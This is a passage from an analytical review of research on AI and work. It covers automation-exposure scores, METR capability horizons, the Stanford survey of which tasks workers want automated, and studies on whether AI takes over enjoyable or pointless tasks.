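These records have an advantage over expert opinion because they show AI at work. But they cover only the tasks people chose to give it, so a 93% success rate can't be assumed to hold for other tasks. Each set of records also covers only one company's customers, and the company has to guess the job from the conversation.

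Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, argue that guessing from chat logs puts too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. If someone asks for help with a letter, for example, the log may not show whether a lawyer or a school secretary is asking. They asked workers directly instead. Equitable Growth's summary of the research, which has the same title, presents the results as the first nationally representative figures on AI use by task.

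Exposure scores explain some of the differences in AI use between occupations and tasks, but far from all. In most occupations where AI is used, fewer than half of the workers use it. Often one worker uses AI and another with the same job title and exposure score does not, a difference that no score for the occupation can explain.

### Checking old scores against what happened

Broady and colleagues compared Frey and Osborne's risk scores with changes in US employment and wages between 2019 and 2024. They could match 70 of the 80 occupations at the top and bottom of Tomlinson and colleagues' ranking.

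| Risk of automation, according to Frey and Osborne | Occupations | Average change in employment | Average change in wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (70% or more) | 36 | −3% | +26% |
| Moderate (30% to 69.9%) | 18 | −6% | +21% |
| Low (under 30%) | 16 | +8% | +22% |

The low-risk occupations did best, as expected from their scores. But the high-risk occupations did slightly better than the moderate-risk ones, and their wages rose the most. Employment fell by 51% among telemarketers, who had a risk of 99%, but rose by 131% among fashion models, who had a risk of 98%.

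These averages give every occupation the same weight regardless of size, so one unusual occupation can shift them. If the occupation "models" were left out, the average for the high-risk group would be a fall of about 6%, the same as for the moderate group. The scores then seem to have separated safe jobs from the rest reasonably well, but to have barely distinguished moderate risk from high risk.

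Higher scores from Tomlinson and colleagues did not go with job losses over these years. Employment rose by 4% in the occupations where AI was most applicable and fell by about 1% in those where it was least applicable. The pandemic hit in the middle of the period, and generative AI was new for most of it, so the comparison can't show what AI will do to these jobs later. Broady and colleagues don't claim that automation caused any of the changes. They conclude that exposure is better read as a sign that a job will be reorganised than as a forecast that it will shrink.

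The Upjohn Institute's *AI exposure and the future of work* supports the same conclusion with official projections up to 2033. Government forecasters expect the number of accountants and engineers to grow, although both occupations are highly exposed to AI. They expect the number of payroll clerks and data-entry workers, who do routine office work, to fall.

Radiology is a well-known case of a job forecast that proved wrong even though the technology arrived. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said ten years ago that "people should stop training radiologists now", because AI would read scans better within five years, or perhaps ten. US regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, they check findings against the patient's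 history, decide what is urgent, talk to colleagues and sign the report. An ageing population also needs more scans.

Employment totals can also miss changes that start with hiring. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. Few of the companies had laid people off, but they described hiring less. Reduced hiring would show up slowly in an occupation's total, and hardly at all in data that stop in 2024.

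### Tasks that are missing from the list

If a task isn't in O*NET, nobody rates it. In *TaskNet*, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (2026) checked how much that matters by asking workers what they do at work. An automated interview system collected 2,726 task descriptions from 132 workers in six occupations, and the researchers condensed them into 202 statements. Another 318 people in the same occupations then rated how relevant and important each one was.

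*Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that 79 of the 202 statements had no counterpart in O*NET and 58 refined a task that was already there. The researchers also held back some workers' accounts to test the new list, which covered 89% of the tasks those workers mentioned, compared with 79% for O*NET.

AI had created or reshaped some of the missing tasks. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks* mentions five of these, including writing prompts and evaluating AI systems in software engineering, and reviewing AI-drafted legal material. So the list goes out of date fastest in the jobs that researchers most want to study.

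The fuller lists raised the estimates of exposure for some occupations and lowered them for others, so researchers can't correct the old scores by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. The study is small, though, and the gap may differ in the hundreds of occupations it didn't cover. In a weaker test against job advertisements, the new list covered 72.5% of the listed activities, barely more than O*NET's 70.2%.

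### How far capability has moved

A score also goes out of date when the machines improve. The evaluator METR tracks this improvement by giving AI models tasks that skilled people have also done and recording how long the people took. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of finishing a task that would take a skilled person a working day, however quickly the model itself works.

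The longest horizons have been growing faster. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At the 2025 pace, a one-hour horizon would grow to about six and a half hours within a year. Before METR's latest update, horizons on its chart were doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), found that models were still improving rapidly and that their abilities were getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks.

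Raters for *GPTs are GPTs* imagined a model that could take in 2,000 words and needed a person to steer it through each step. Today's models can write and run their own software, so many tasks that needed specially built software in 2023 no longer do. The 2023 labels almost certainly understate what AI can now do at a computer. They are still useful for showing which kinds of work early language models suited, but the figure of 19% of workers having half their tasks exposed is badly out of date as a description of today.

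METR's tasks are mostly software and research, so even a very long horizon is little evidence that a machine could do the work of a care worker or an electrician. Progress is also uneven within research, and Newsroom America describes two harder-to-check tasks on which models did poorly. When models designed new tests for AI systems, METR's staff found none of the designs useful, and when models graded philosophical arguments, they did worse than people. One likely reason is that developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in coding and mathematics than in work where success is vague or takes months to show.

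### Whether anyone wants the result

Two primary school teachers may have the same marking to do, yet one would hand it to a machine right away and the other would rather keep it. The routine score, exposure, costs and the model's time horizon are the same for both. Better data on capability would not show this difference, because it lies in what the teachers want.

Usage records come closest to showing what people want AI to do, because people often use it for work they would like help with. But people also use it because a manager expects them to, and avoid it for many reasons. New York's teachers, for example, aren't allowed to grade with AI. If few of them do, the logs can't show whether they dislike the idea or are obeying the rule. The pupils whose work is graded don't appear in the logs.

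A low score also doesn't mean that people want to keep a task. Dishwashers had no exposed tasks in 2023, but nobody asked them whether they wanted a machine to do some of their work.

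## Do workers want the automation that is possible?

Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues at Stanford ran the first large-scale survey that asked workers whether they wanted AI to do particular tasks and asked AI specialists whether it could do the same tasks. The two sets of answers barely matched, so whether AI can do a task is a poor predictor of whether the people who do it want it automated. The survey is less reliable on which particular tasks workers would hand over, because few people rated each task and they often disagreed.

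### How the Stanford survey worked

The researchers started from O*NET's list of tasks. They had a language model pick out the ones people can do on a computer, so the survey does not cover most physical work, such as building or nursing care. They also dropped tasks that people do less than once a month. They recruited workers through Prolific and Upwork, two websites where people find paid online work, and through LinkedIn and flyers. They kept an occupation only if at least ten people from it took part, which left 1,500 workers, 104 occupations and 844 tasks.

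Each worker first answered five questions aloud about their job, including how they pictured using AI in it. They then rated tasks from their own occupation, skipping any they had never done. Before the main question about each task, they answered two others meant to make them think about what they might lose. The first asked, if AI could do the task completely, "how worried would you be that your job will be replaced?" The second asked, "Without thinking about salary, how much do you enjoy doing this task?"

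The main question asked workers to suppose that an AI could handle the task from start to finish, and to say how much they wanted that. People answered on a scale of 1 (not at all), 2 (slightly), 3 (moderately), 4 (a lot) and 5 (entirely). Those who chose 3 or more then ticked their reasons.

Workers next considered whether the task involved physical action, high-stakes decisions, expertise or dealing with people. Then they placed the task on the Human Agency Scale, from AI alone (H1) to continuous human involvement (H5).

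The researchers also recruited 52 AI experts: 25 PhD students, six postdocs, six professors and 15 people from industry. The experts used the same two scales to rate what AI agents could do at the time and how much human involvement each task required. At least two experts rated every task, and they agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.54 for capability and 0.51 for human involvement. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised against drawing even tentative conclusions below 0.667. So the ratings of what AI could do are also uncertain, and they come from people who knew AI well but had probably not done most of the jobs.

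### Which tasks workers want to hand over

Workers' average rating of their desire for automation was above 3 for 46.1% of the tasks, which Shao and colleagues describe as a positive attitude. Few averages were strongly for or against automation, with 7.1% of tasks at 4 or more and 6.2% at 2 or less.

The cutoff at 3 is also more arbitrary than it looks. The scale has no negative half, because even a 2 means that people slightly want the task automated. A task that averages 3.1 counts as wanted and one that averages 2.9 doesn't, though workers feel much the same about both. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), a later work on AI benchmarks that reuses the ratings, counts desire as strong only from 3.5 upwards.

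The tasks at the two ends of the ranking are easier to interpret.

| Wanted most | Average | Wanted least | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax preparers: scheduling appointments with clients | 5.00 | Ticket agents: tracing lost baggage | 1.50 |
| Emergency call handlers: keeping files such as staff rosters | 4.67 | Logistics analysts: contacting possible suppliers | 1.50 |
| Payroll clerks: correcting earlier pay errors | 4.60 | Editors: writing stories and articles | 1.60 |
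| Statisticians: reporting results in graphs and tables | 4.50 | Librarians: cataloguing books and films | 1.67 |
| Data entry keyers: storing finished documents | 4.33 | Graphic designers: creating designs and sample layouts | 1.78 |

Most of the tasks that workers want automated involve keeping records, while many of those they want to keep involve making something or dealing with people. But librarians wanted to keep cataloguing books, which looks as routine as filing documents. Economists once guessed whether a task could be automated from how routine it was, and guessing what workers want in the same way would give the wrong answer for cataloguing.

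Opposition was strongest in arts, design and media, where only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating above 3. Workers there were still open to some uses of AI. One art director wanted it to make the workflow less tedious, but added "No content creation." Another would use it to summarise tasks and tidy up writing, but never to replace artists.

When workers gave a rating of 3 or more, their most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work, which they selected 69.4% of the time. They selected repetitiveness and better quality 46.6% of the time each, and stress 25.5% of the time.

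Workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed or tasks whose automation made them fear for their jobs. Their desire for automation had a correlation of −0.28 with enjoyment and −0.22 with fear of job loss, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship and 0 is none. Its correlation with the experts' ratings of capability was 0.17. None of these correlations is strong, but desire seems to depend at least as much on what the work means to people as on whether a machine can do it.

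In spoken answers about how they pictured using AI, 28% of workers voiced some fear or other negative feeling. Of that group, 45% distrusted AI's accuracy or ability, 23% feared losing their jobs and about 16% thought AI lacked human qualities. Stanford's own summary, *What workers really want from AI* (2025), leaves out the 28% and reports that 45% of workers doubted AI's reliability, but the correct figure for the whole sample is about 13%.

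### How far to trust the ratings of single tasks

A tax preparer's appointments scored a perfect 5.00, but that average may come from only a few tax preparers. The researchers collected 7,016 ratings, including some for occupations they later dropped, so the average task in the final set had at most about eight ratings. Many of the extreme averages, such as 4.67 and 4.33, are exact thirds, as they would be with three or six raters.

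People who do the same task differ in how much they want it automated. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues found that only about 5% of the remaining variation in desire for automation lay between tasks. The rest lay between people rating the same task.

Their figures imply that tasks typically differ from the overall average by about a quarter of a point, while individual ratings of one task vary by about 1.1 points. The average of eight ratings has a chance error of about 0.4 points, which is larger than a typical task's distance from the overall average. If Stanford ran the survey again with different people, many tasks near the middle would probably switch sides. This noise also weakens correlations, so the true correlation between desire and capability may be somewhat higher than 0.17.

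Shao and colleagues checked the problem by keeping only 238 tasks on which raters agreed more than usual and whose average rating was far from the middle. The share of variation that was between tasks rose to about 40%, but it was bound to rise because they had selected the tasks for agreement and distance from the middle. The check is more useful as evidence for the overall proportions, since wanted and unwanted tasks made up nearly the same shares of the smaller set. The survey is better evidence about workers' tasks in general than about any single task, such as whether librarians want cataloguing automated.

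Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the workers. Those with more than ten years' experience scored 0.23 points higher on wanting automation than those with one or two years. That is almost as large as the typical gap between a task's score and the average.

Workers' desire for automation also depends on how they see the task. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers the Stanford questions on desire and collaboration, and had them rate how pointless each task felt. The idea comes from the anthropologist David Graeber, who argued that many people hold jobs they privately consider useless. Among people who rated the same task, finding it one standard deviation more pointless was associated with a 0.39-point higher desire to hand it over. This is larger than the typical difference between tasks in the Stanford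 data, though the two surveys covered different tasks.

There is often no single answer to whether workers want a task automated. An average rating of 3 could mean that all the raters feel lukewarm about the task, or that half want to be rid of it and half want to keep it.

### How much human involvement is needed, and how much do people want?

On the Human Agency Scale, workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than experts for 47.5% of tasks and a lower one for 25.6%. On 16.4% of tasks, workers chose a level two steps higher, according to Shao and colleagues' project site. Random disagreement would produce roughly equal numbers of higher and lower answers, so workers seem to see a larger role for people than experts do.

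Workers most often chose H3, an equal partnership, which came first in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Editors were the only workers who mostly chose H5. The experts chose H5 only for mathematicians and aerospace engineers, but the engineers mostly chose H3. One mathematician told the researchers that AI was useless for the work at that time. That remark and the experts' rating of mathematics are now out of date.

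Shao and colleagues asked workers "how much of your collaboration would be needed to complete this task effectively?" They call the answers the workers' "desired" level of human agency, but that isn't quite what the question measures, because a worker can think that a task needs human help without wanting to give any, or enjoy a task that AI could do alone. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* later also treats these answers as the amount of human involvement that workers would like to keep.

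The gap between workers and experts could therefore have several causes. Workers may know about parts of the job that the experts can't see, such as which clients will be upset by an automated reply. They may underestimate AI, or they may call something necessary when they would just like to keep it. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right. If workers do see something the experts miss, employers who follow the experts will get worse work. A demonstration might change the minds of workers who underestimate AI.

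*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses the same five levels to classify how much control people kept in 250,000 conversations with AI. That amount may differ from both what the task needed and what they wanted.

People can also want AI to do nearly all of a task while they make the final decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults how they would like AI to perform everyday and work activities. For scheduling appointments, about 77% of the answers described AI taking action or producing the result by itself. One person wanted it to find a time that suited everyone but ask for approval before confirming. This person might give a 4 or 5 on Stanford's first question and still say on the second that some collaboration was needed, because they want to hand over the work but keep the decision.

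Shao and colleagues also used the experts' answers to suggest which skills might become more valuable. They ranked skills by average pay and then by how much human involvement the related tasks seemed to need. Teaching and training others came 21st by pay and second by human involvement, but only four tasks in the database supported that second place. Stanford's summary goes further and predicts that salaries for analysing information will probably fall. The ranking can't support that prediction, because it uses pay from a single year and no data on how employers respond to AI.

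### The four zones

Putting desire and capability together gives four groups of tasks, which Shao and colleagues call zones.

| Zone | Workers want it automated | AI could do it in early 2025 | Tasks | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | Yes | Yes | 364 | 43.1% | Scheduling appointments with clients |
| Red light | No | Yes | 267 | 31.6% | Preparing meeting agendas |
| R&D opportunity | Yes | No | 107 | 12.7% | Monitoring budgets |
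| Low priority | No | No | 106 | 12.6% | Writing creative content |

The examples come from Stanford's summary, which explicitly assigns a zone only to monitoring budgets. It describes automation as welcome for scheduling and unwanted for agendas and creative content, which it lists together, so the exact places of these three in the table are inferred.

The researchers see green light tasks as the best candidates for AI agents. They advise caution about red light tasks because workers may resist and the wider effects may be bad. They think research could do the most good on R&D opportunity tasks, and they consider low priority tasks the least urgent.

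The two wanted zones hold 55.8% of tasks, although only 46.1% score above 3. The study's text doesn't explain the difference or state where the zones divide. Tasks averaging exactly 3 may count as wanted, and such averages would be common when only a few people rate each task. If so, the wanted zones include about 80 tasks that the researchers leave out when they count positive attitudes.

The zones reflect the wishes of only the people who do the work. The tax preparers' clients were not asked whether software should arrange their appointments.

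### Do start-ups ignore what workers want?

Shao and colleagues checked whether companies funded by Y Combinator, an American investor in start-ups, were building what workers wanted. A language model identified 1,723 AI companies among 5,156 and matched each to the tasks its product was meant for. The study's best-known finding is that 41.0% of these matches were to tasks in the red light and low priority zones, which the researchers describe as a critical mismatch.

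But 44.2% of all tasks are in those two zones. If the companies had picked tasks at random, they would have landed on unwanted ones slightly more often than they did. The researchers found no significant difference between the zones in the average number of companies per task. So start-ups don't seem to prefer unwanted work, but they do seem to choose their products with little regard for workers' wishes, which is still a fair criticism.

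The figure has also changed as people have repeated it. Shao and colleagues sometimes describe it as 41% of companies, though a company could match many tasks. Stanford's summary calls it 41% of tasks and concludes that much of the AI in use is either unwanted or impossible. The start-up data can't support that conclusion because they show what companies offer, not what employers use. They also don't show how much money went into each product.

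The researchers also compared workers' desire for automation with chatbot use. The ten occupations with the highest average desire accounted for just 1.26% of use of Anthropic's chatbot Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. The researchers took this as a sign that chatbot records miss what workers need.

Whether 1.26% is low depends on which occupations the total covers. If it covers all of O*NET's 900 or so, ten average ones would account for about 1.1% of use, so 1.26% is unremarkable. If it covers only the 104 in the survey, ten would account for nearly 10%, so 1.26% is low. Even then, the ten might be small occupations, and the researchers don't report how many people work in them. Some of the help workers most want, such as booking appointments and updating records, also requires access to an office's systems, which chatbots in early 2025 often didn't have.

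Shao and colleagues used a language model to match 1,222 papers on AI agents to the tasks, and found the papers more concentrated in the R&D opportunity zone. But the model matched 1,169 of them to a single task, in which computer scientists apply their expertise to create new technology. Almost any paper about AI agents fits that description, so the result may reflect the matching more than researchers' priorities.

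*JobBench* (2026) tests AI agents on 130 tasks from 35 professions, all based on work that people in the Stanford survey most wanted to delegate. In one task, the agent does a reporter's fact-checking across several source documents. The benchmark gives developers a reason to improve agents at work that people want to hand over. It also shares the survey's weakness. Few people rated each duty, so some duties may rank as most wanted partly because their raters happened to be enthusiastic.

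### Who took part

Shao and colleagues recruited about 1,060 people through Prolific, 184 through Upwork and 434 through LinkedIn and flyers, then filtered the sample. The final sample is spread across sectors much like the US workforce, though it is somewhat younger. It is not a random sample. People who sign up for online surveys may be more comfortable with software than their colleagues, and a freelancer who sells finished work might gain from automation that would put an employee out of work.

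Some of the job titles are also imprecise. One participant listed as an aerospace engineer with one to two years of experience said in the interview that they were still an undergraduate. The researchers acknowledge that some workers may have held back because they worried about surveillance or their jobs.

Epoch AI, a research group, used a better sampling method in July 2026. It surveyed 1,106 employed US adults from a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits from a sample of postal addresses, so people can't volunteer to join. One in five said that AI now does all or nearly all of some task that they or their team used to give to a colleague or contractor. Data analysis was the most common, at 7.1%. But the survey measured what people had handed over, not whether they were glad to. Nobody seems to have asked a sample like this the Stanford question about desire.

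### What happens to the map as machines improve

The capability ratings date from early 2025, and AI agents can now do much more. The table below is an illustration, not a forecast, of how the map would change if AI became able to do every task on it while workers' desire for automation stayed as originally rated.

| Zone | Early 2025 | Half of the remaining tasks become possible | All tasks become possible |
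|---|---|---|---|
| Green light | 364 | 418 | 471 |
| Red light | 267 | 320 | 373 |
| R&D opportunity | 107 | 53 | 0 |
| Low priority | 106 | 53 | 0 |

When it becomes possible to automate a task, it moves from the R&D opportunity zone to the green zone, or from the low priority zone to the red zone. Workers can then hand over budget monitoring, for example, and an employer can automate creative writing against the writers' wishes. In the last column, two of the four zones are empty, and tasks are sorted only by whether workers want them automated.

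The red light zone grows by about 40%, from 267 to 373 tasks, even though workers' preferences stay the same. The added tasks had been labeled "low priority", which is misleading for anyone who wants to protect that work. They were low priority for AI developers, but workers who wanted to keep them had a reason to start negotiating before the technology arrived.

The last column is still some way off if "possible" means that AI can do the whole task alone. *The Delegation Divide* rated AI agents in October 2026 and found that they could at least partly take over tasks that fill 35.2% of the world's working time, but could fully take over only 2.5%. Those figures include farming, building and other physical work that the Stanford survey left out. They also suggest that the Stanford experts were fairly generous in early 2025, when they judged that AI could do three quarters of the tasks.

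### Would desire stay the same?

The illustration depends on desire staying fixed, and the evidence on that is indirect. If people follow the Stanford instruction to assume a fully capable AI, better machines shouldn't change their answers. Wheeler and colleagues give a reason to doubt that people follow it. Between April and July 2026 they asked almost the same question, with the same opening supposition, and also asked how much people trusted an AI agent with the task. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale went with about 0.47 points more desire for automation. This held after they adjusted for people's general attitude to AI.

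People's trust in a machine may depend on whose interests it serves as well as on its competence. If a good part of that trust depends on competence, workers would want more tasks automated as machines improved. But fear of losing their jobs could make them want less automation, because the threat becomes more real as machines get better. Surveys that follow attitudes over several years can help settle this, but they mostly cover the general public rather than workers.

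A repeat of the Stanford survey would be the best test. Shao and colleagues wrote that future rounds would be essential, but the list of follow-up work on their project site, which runs to May 2026, doesn't include one. The closest substitute is the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, in which five workplace activities had an average desire score of 1.96 on a scale from 0 to 4. This equals 2.96 on Stanford's scale, again almost exactly in the middle. Only 11.1% of the answers about work favoured handing over the whole task.

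The match is reassuring about the general level of desire for automation, but it can't show whether workers have changed their minds. The 289 participants all had experience with AI and came mostly from Prolific. They rated activities the researchers chose, whether or not these were part of their own jobs. Wheeler and colleagues found less desire for automation at work than in travel (2.40) or communication (2.37), and the least in mental health and emotional support (1.51).

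There is even less evidence from outside the United States. *If AI Can Do It, It Should?* reports a survey of 17 science and engineering students at the Graz University of Technology in Austria. The students seemed more open to full automation than people in earlier studies, though they resisted it for personal and socially meaningful tasks. Seventeen students can't represent Austria's workers, and most of them had probably not yet started the careers they were asked about.

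*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a much larger survey, about jobs rather than tasks. It covered 8,234 working-age adults in Denmark, India, the United Kingdom and the United States in June and July 2026. Most workers would leave their job if guaranteed their current salary, but one in five would stay even if guaranteed 120% of it. That share was much the same among low, middle and high earners. This result is compatible with a strong desire to automate particular tasks, because people who would refuse to give up their whole job for money may still be happy to give up its paperwork.

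Among the workers Jacobs could classify, 38% of Americans valued their job mainly for pay and benefits, compared with 19% of Danes. Someone who works mainly for the money may have little attachment to a task but a lot to lose if automating it eliminates their job. A Danish payroll clerk, with a more generous safety net, might be more attached to the task and have less to lose. American ratings are therefore a poor guide to which tasks Danish workers would want automated, even when the tasks are identical.

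## Does AI take over the tasks people would like to be rid of?

A common promise is that AI will take over the drudgery and leave people the rewarding work. Workers in the Stanford survey hoped for this, since their usual reason for wanting a task automated was to free up time for something more valuable. But in *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 62% of American adults expected most of the jobs available in an AI economy to be dull and unfulfilling.

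The evidence so far doesn't show that AI mostly reaches the tasks people dislike. AI seems to reach enjoyable work about as readily as dull work, and perhaps slightly more readily, though the differences are small and the measurements rough.

### What inventors have aimed AI at

In *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers to rate tasks they knew well from their own jobs. The survey covered 171 tasks in 22 occupations. Workers answered 33 questions about what each task meant to them, such as whether it felt pointless, gave them freedom, helped them build relationships or protected their standing at work.

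To cover more of the economy, the researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o answer the same questions in the role of a professional in the relevant occupation. It rated 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations.

To identify the tasks AI was likely to affect, Ranjit and colleagues used a patent-based index from Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2023), *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations*. The index compares the description of each O*NET task with the titles and summaries of 24,758 AI patents filed in the United States between 2015 and 2022. The closer in meaning the best-matching patent is, the higher the task scores. Ranjit and colleagues counted a task as exposed if it scored in the top quarter, then compared 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones.

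Seven of the 33 qualities differed between the two groups.

| Quality of the task | Exposed tasks compared with less exposed ones (points on a five-point scale) | Same direction in the workers' own ratings? |
|---|---|---|
| Needs new ideas or creativity | +0.29 | No |
| Makes the worker feel happy | +0.13 | Yes |
| Gives freedom in how to do it | +0.11 | Yes |
| Benefits from meeting in person | −0.23 | Yes |
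| Needs awareness of others' emotions | −0.21 | Yes |
| Builds relationships | −0.15 | Yes |
| Makes the worker feel socially supported | −0.11 | Yes |

The tasks exposed to AI include an art director working out a basic layout and an actuary building probability tables for fires and natural disasters. Less exposed tasks include a school counsellor helping a student with personal problems and an estate agent presenting an offer to a seller.

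The tasks more exposed to AI gave people slightly more pleasure and freedom, while the less exposed ones involved more contact with other people. These data support a much more modest claim than Ranjit and colleagues' conclusion that the central risk of AI at work is "mass demoralization" and not mass unemployment.

### How far to trust the differences

The researchers counted a difference if it was statistically significant and at least 0.1 points. A gap of 0.1 would result if one worker in ten gave a rating one point higher and everyone else answered the same. The differences for happiness and freedom are barely larger than 0.1. Ranjit and colleagues point out that the gaps are often much larger within particular sectors, such as the arts.

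The largest difference, in creativity, depends entirely on GPT-4o's ratings. When the researchers used only the workers' ratings, the other six differences kept the same direction, but the one in creativity did not hold. They suggest that workers underestimated how novel their tasks were. It seems at least as likely that GPT-4o overestimated their novelty, since the workers had done the tasks and the model had only a short description of each.

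The patent index also uses that description, which is a further problem. A verb such as "design" could bring a task closer to the text of a patent and also lead a language model to call the task creative, whatever the work is like in practice. The workers' own ratings don't have this weakness, which is a good reason to give more weight to the six differences they support. But there were only 620 ratings, and the researchers favoured exposed tasks when choosing which ones to ask about, so they probably had few less-exposed tasks for comparison.

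The results on pointlessness bear most directly on the promise, because exposed tasks should have felt more pointless if AI were mostly taking over drudgery. Five of the 33 questions asked about pointlessness, and none showed a difference that met the researchers' standard. But GPT-4o was poor at recognising drudgery. On a scale from 0 to 4, it gave lawyers' drafting of wills, leases and contracts a pointlessness score of 0, while people who knew the task gave it 1.93. Because GPT-4o rated hardly any work as pointless, its scores can't show which pointless work AI affects.

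The index has its own problems. Its closest match for operators of computer-controlled machine tools paired the task of changing a machine's program with a patent for recording network changes on a blockchain. It ranks proofreaders among the 20 least affected occupations, although the Stanford experts thought AI could do most of a proofreader's tasks alone. The patents also stop in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, so the index shows what inventors were working on before chatbots became common. That is a poor guide to what AI does at work now.

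### What people give to chatbots

Records of chatbot use are more current, and at first sight they support the same conclusion. In *What Work is AI Actually Doing?*, Agarwal, Agarwal and Rana (2025) used Anthropic's data on four million conversations with Claude and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro score the matching O*NET tasks on qualities such as creativity, complexity and routine. People used Claude most for tasks that scored high on creativity and complexity and low on routine.

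The label "creative" again came from a language model. Just 5% of the tasks accounted for 59% of the conversations. Computing and mathematics make up about a third of conversations on Claude's consumer service, so the result may mostly show that programmers took up Claude early and that a language model labels programming as creative.

In January, Anthropic (2026) instead estimated how much schooling each task requires. The tasks people brought to Claude needed an average of 14.4 years, compared with 13.2 years for all tasks in the economy. If those tasks disappeared from people's jobs, the remaining work would require less skill on average. Travel agents, for example, would lose complex planning and keep routine ticket buying. A few occupations, such as real estate managers, would lose their simpler tasks instead. Anthropic does not predict that this will happen, since employers could fill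 the freed time with other work.

The schooling a task requires is a rough measure of how much people enjoy it. Some work that takes a degree to understand is very dull, and many people like work that doesn't take one. People who use Claude for a task don't necessarily give the task up. In 52% of the conversations they worked on it with Claude, and in 45% they handed it over. A travel agent who asks Claude for ideas for a week in Portugal may enjoy the planning more than before.

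How workers feel after the change is better evidence, though there is little of it so far. *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) describes people who found their work less satisfying once AI did the parts that had given them a sense of craft. The loss was greatest among those who made things, such as the people who wrote the code. Testers, whose skill lies in judging software, felt that AI gave them more of their own kind of work, and one enjoyed it as much as ever. Both groups worked in the same industry with the same kind of tool, but their satisfaction depended on whether AI did the part of the job they were proud of.

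### What workers would choose to hand over

Workers have a fairly clear idea of which tasks they would like to lose. A survey by Ghia and colleagues found a link between wanting a task automated and finding it pointless. Respondents rated five statements about each task, including "If I stopped doing this task, nothing important would change". The researchers combined the ratings into a single score because people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others.

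High-scoring tasks were mostly routine or administrative, such as processing loan applications. Low-scoring tasks involved making decisions or working with others, such as planning a fundraising event or discussing lesson schedules with colleagues. The same person could see different tasks within a job very differently. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but saw less meaning in recording patients' vital signs.

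Workers also thought AI would need less help with pointless tasks. Each standard deviation increase in pointlessness was associated with a rating 0.22 points lower on the five-step Human Agency Scale. Ghia and colleagues take this as a sign that AI could handle the tasks people want to hand over.

There are other possible explanations. The same people answered all the questions, so someone fed up with a task may have marked it as pointless, unwanted and easy because of that mood. Workers may also have cared less about the results of pointless tasks, for which they preferred a fast, simple AI to one that was precise and explained itself. A bank clerk who finds loan applications tedious may be content with an AI that handles them quickly, but the family waiting for a mortgage would want it to be careful. Ghia and colleagues acknowledge that a task that feels pointless may still serve a purpose,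 such as legal compliance.

These findings seem to contradict those of Ranjit and colleagues, but the two studies share some researchers and used the same 202 workers and 171 tasks. They compared the workers' feelings with different things. Ranjit and colleagues used patents, which show where inventors have directed the technology, while Ghia and colleagues used what workers wanted from AI and thought it could do. Workers can be eager to give up pointless tasks while inventors work on other tasks, or on all kinds of tasks at once. Septiandri and colleagues found patents for managing health records as well as for analysing scans, so a hospital that bought both inventions would relieve its staff of some paperwork and some of their most skilled work.

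AI is therefore most likely to take over unwanted tasks for people who can choose what to hand over. A self-employed designer can let AI resize images and keep the concept work for herself. Ranjit and colleagues note that managers, suppliers and technical teams usually make this choice, often under pressure to improve efficiency. An employer that wants to save money has no particular reason to start with the tasks its staff dislike.

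The design of a tool can also determine which part of a task the worker keeps. Software that produces a whole advertising campaign from a one-line request leaves a marketing specialist to correct its draft. Ranjit and colleagues suggest that the software could instead ask her for two or three ideas before it writes anything, or let her switch AI off for brainstorming and on for formatting. They haven't tested whether these designs keep the work satisfying.

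In the study, 197 people who build or work closely with AI also described how they would design it for the same tasks, and their answers differed from what workers wanted. Workers preferred straightforward, practical and tolerant systems, while developers leaned towards polite, imaginative and strict ones. In the language model's ratings, the widest gap was over politeness, averaging about 1.6 points across the sectors where it was significant. In people's own ratings, the politeness gap was 1.2 points, and workers and developers differed by at least 0.8 points on every trait. Some of this difference is probably ordinary disagreement between individuals, so the study is only weak evidence that developers misjudge workers in particular ways.

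### Why keep a task that a machine could do?

Workers may want to keep a task that a machine would do just as well, which can seem irrational to an employer. In the Stanford study, workers who enjoyed a task were less keen to automate it, but enjoyment is only one of several reasons for wanting to keep a task.

Ranjit and colleagues based some of their questions on a theory by the psychologists Richard Hackman and Greg Oldham. It holds that work is satisfying when people care about a task, are personally responsible for how it turns out, and learn that they did it well. A machine can take away the responsibility without affecting the other two conditions. An art director who receives a good layout from an AI system may care about it and know that it is good, but she didn't make it. A system that made better layouts wouldn't change that.

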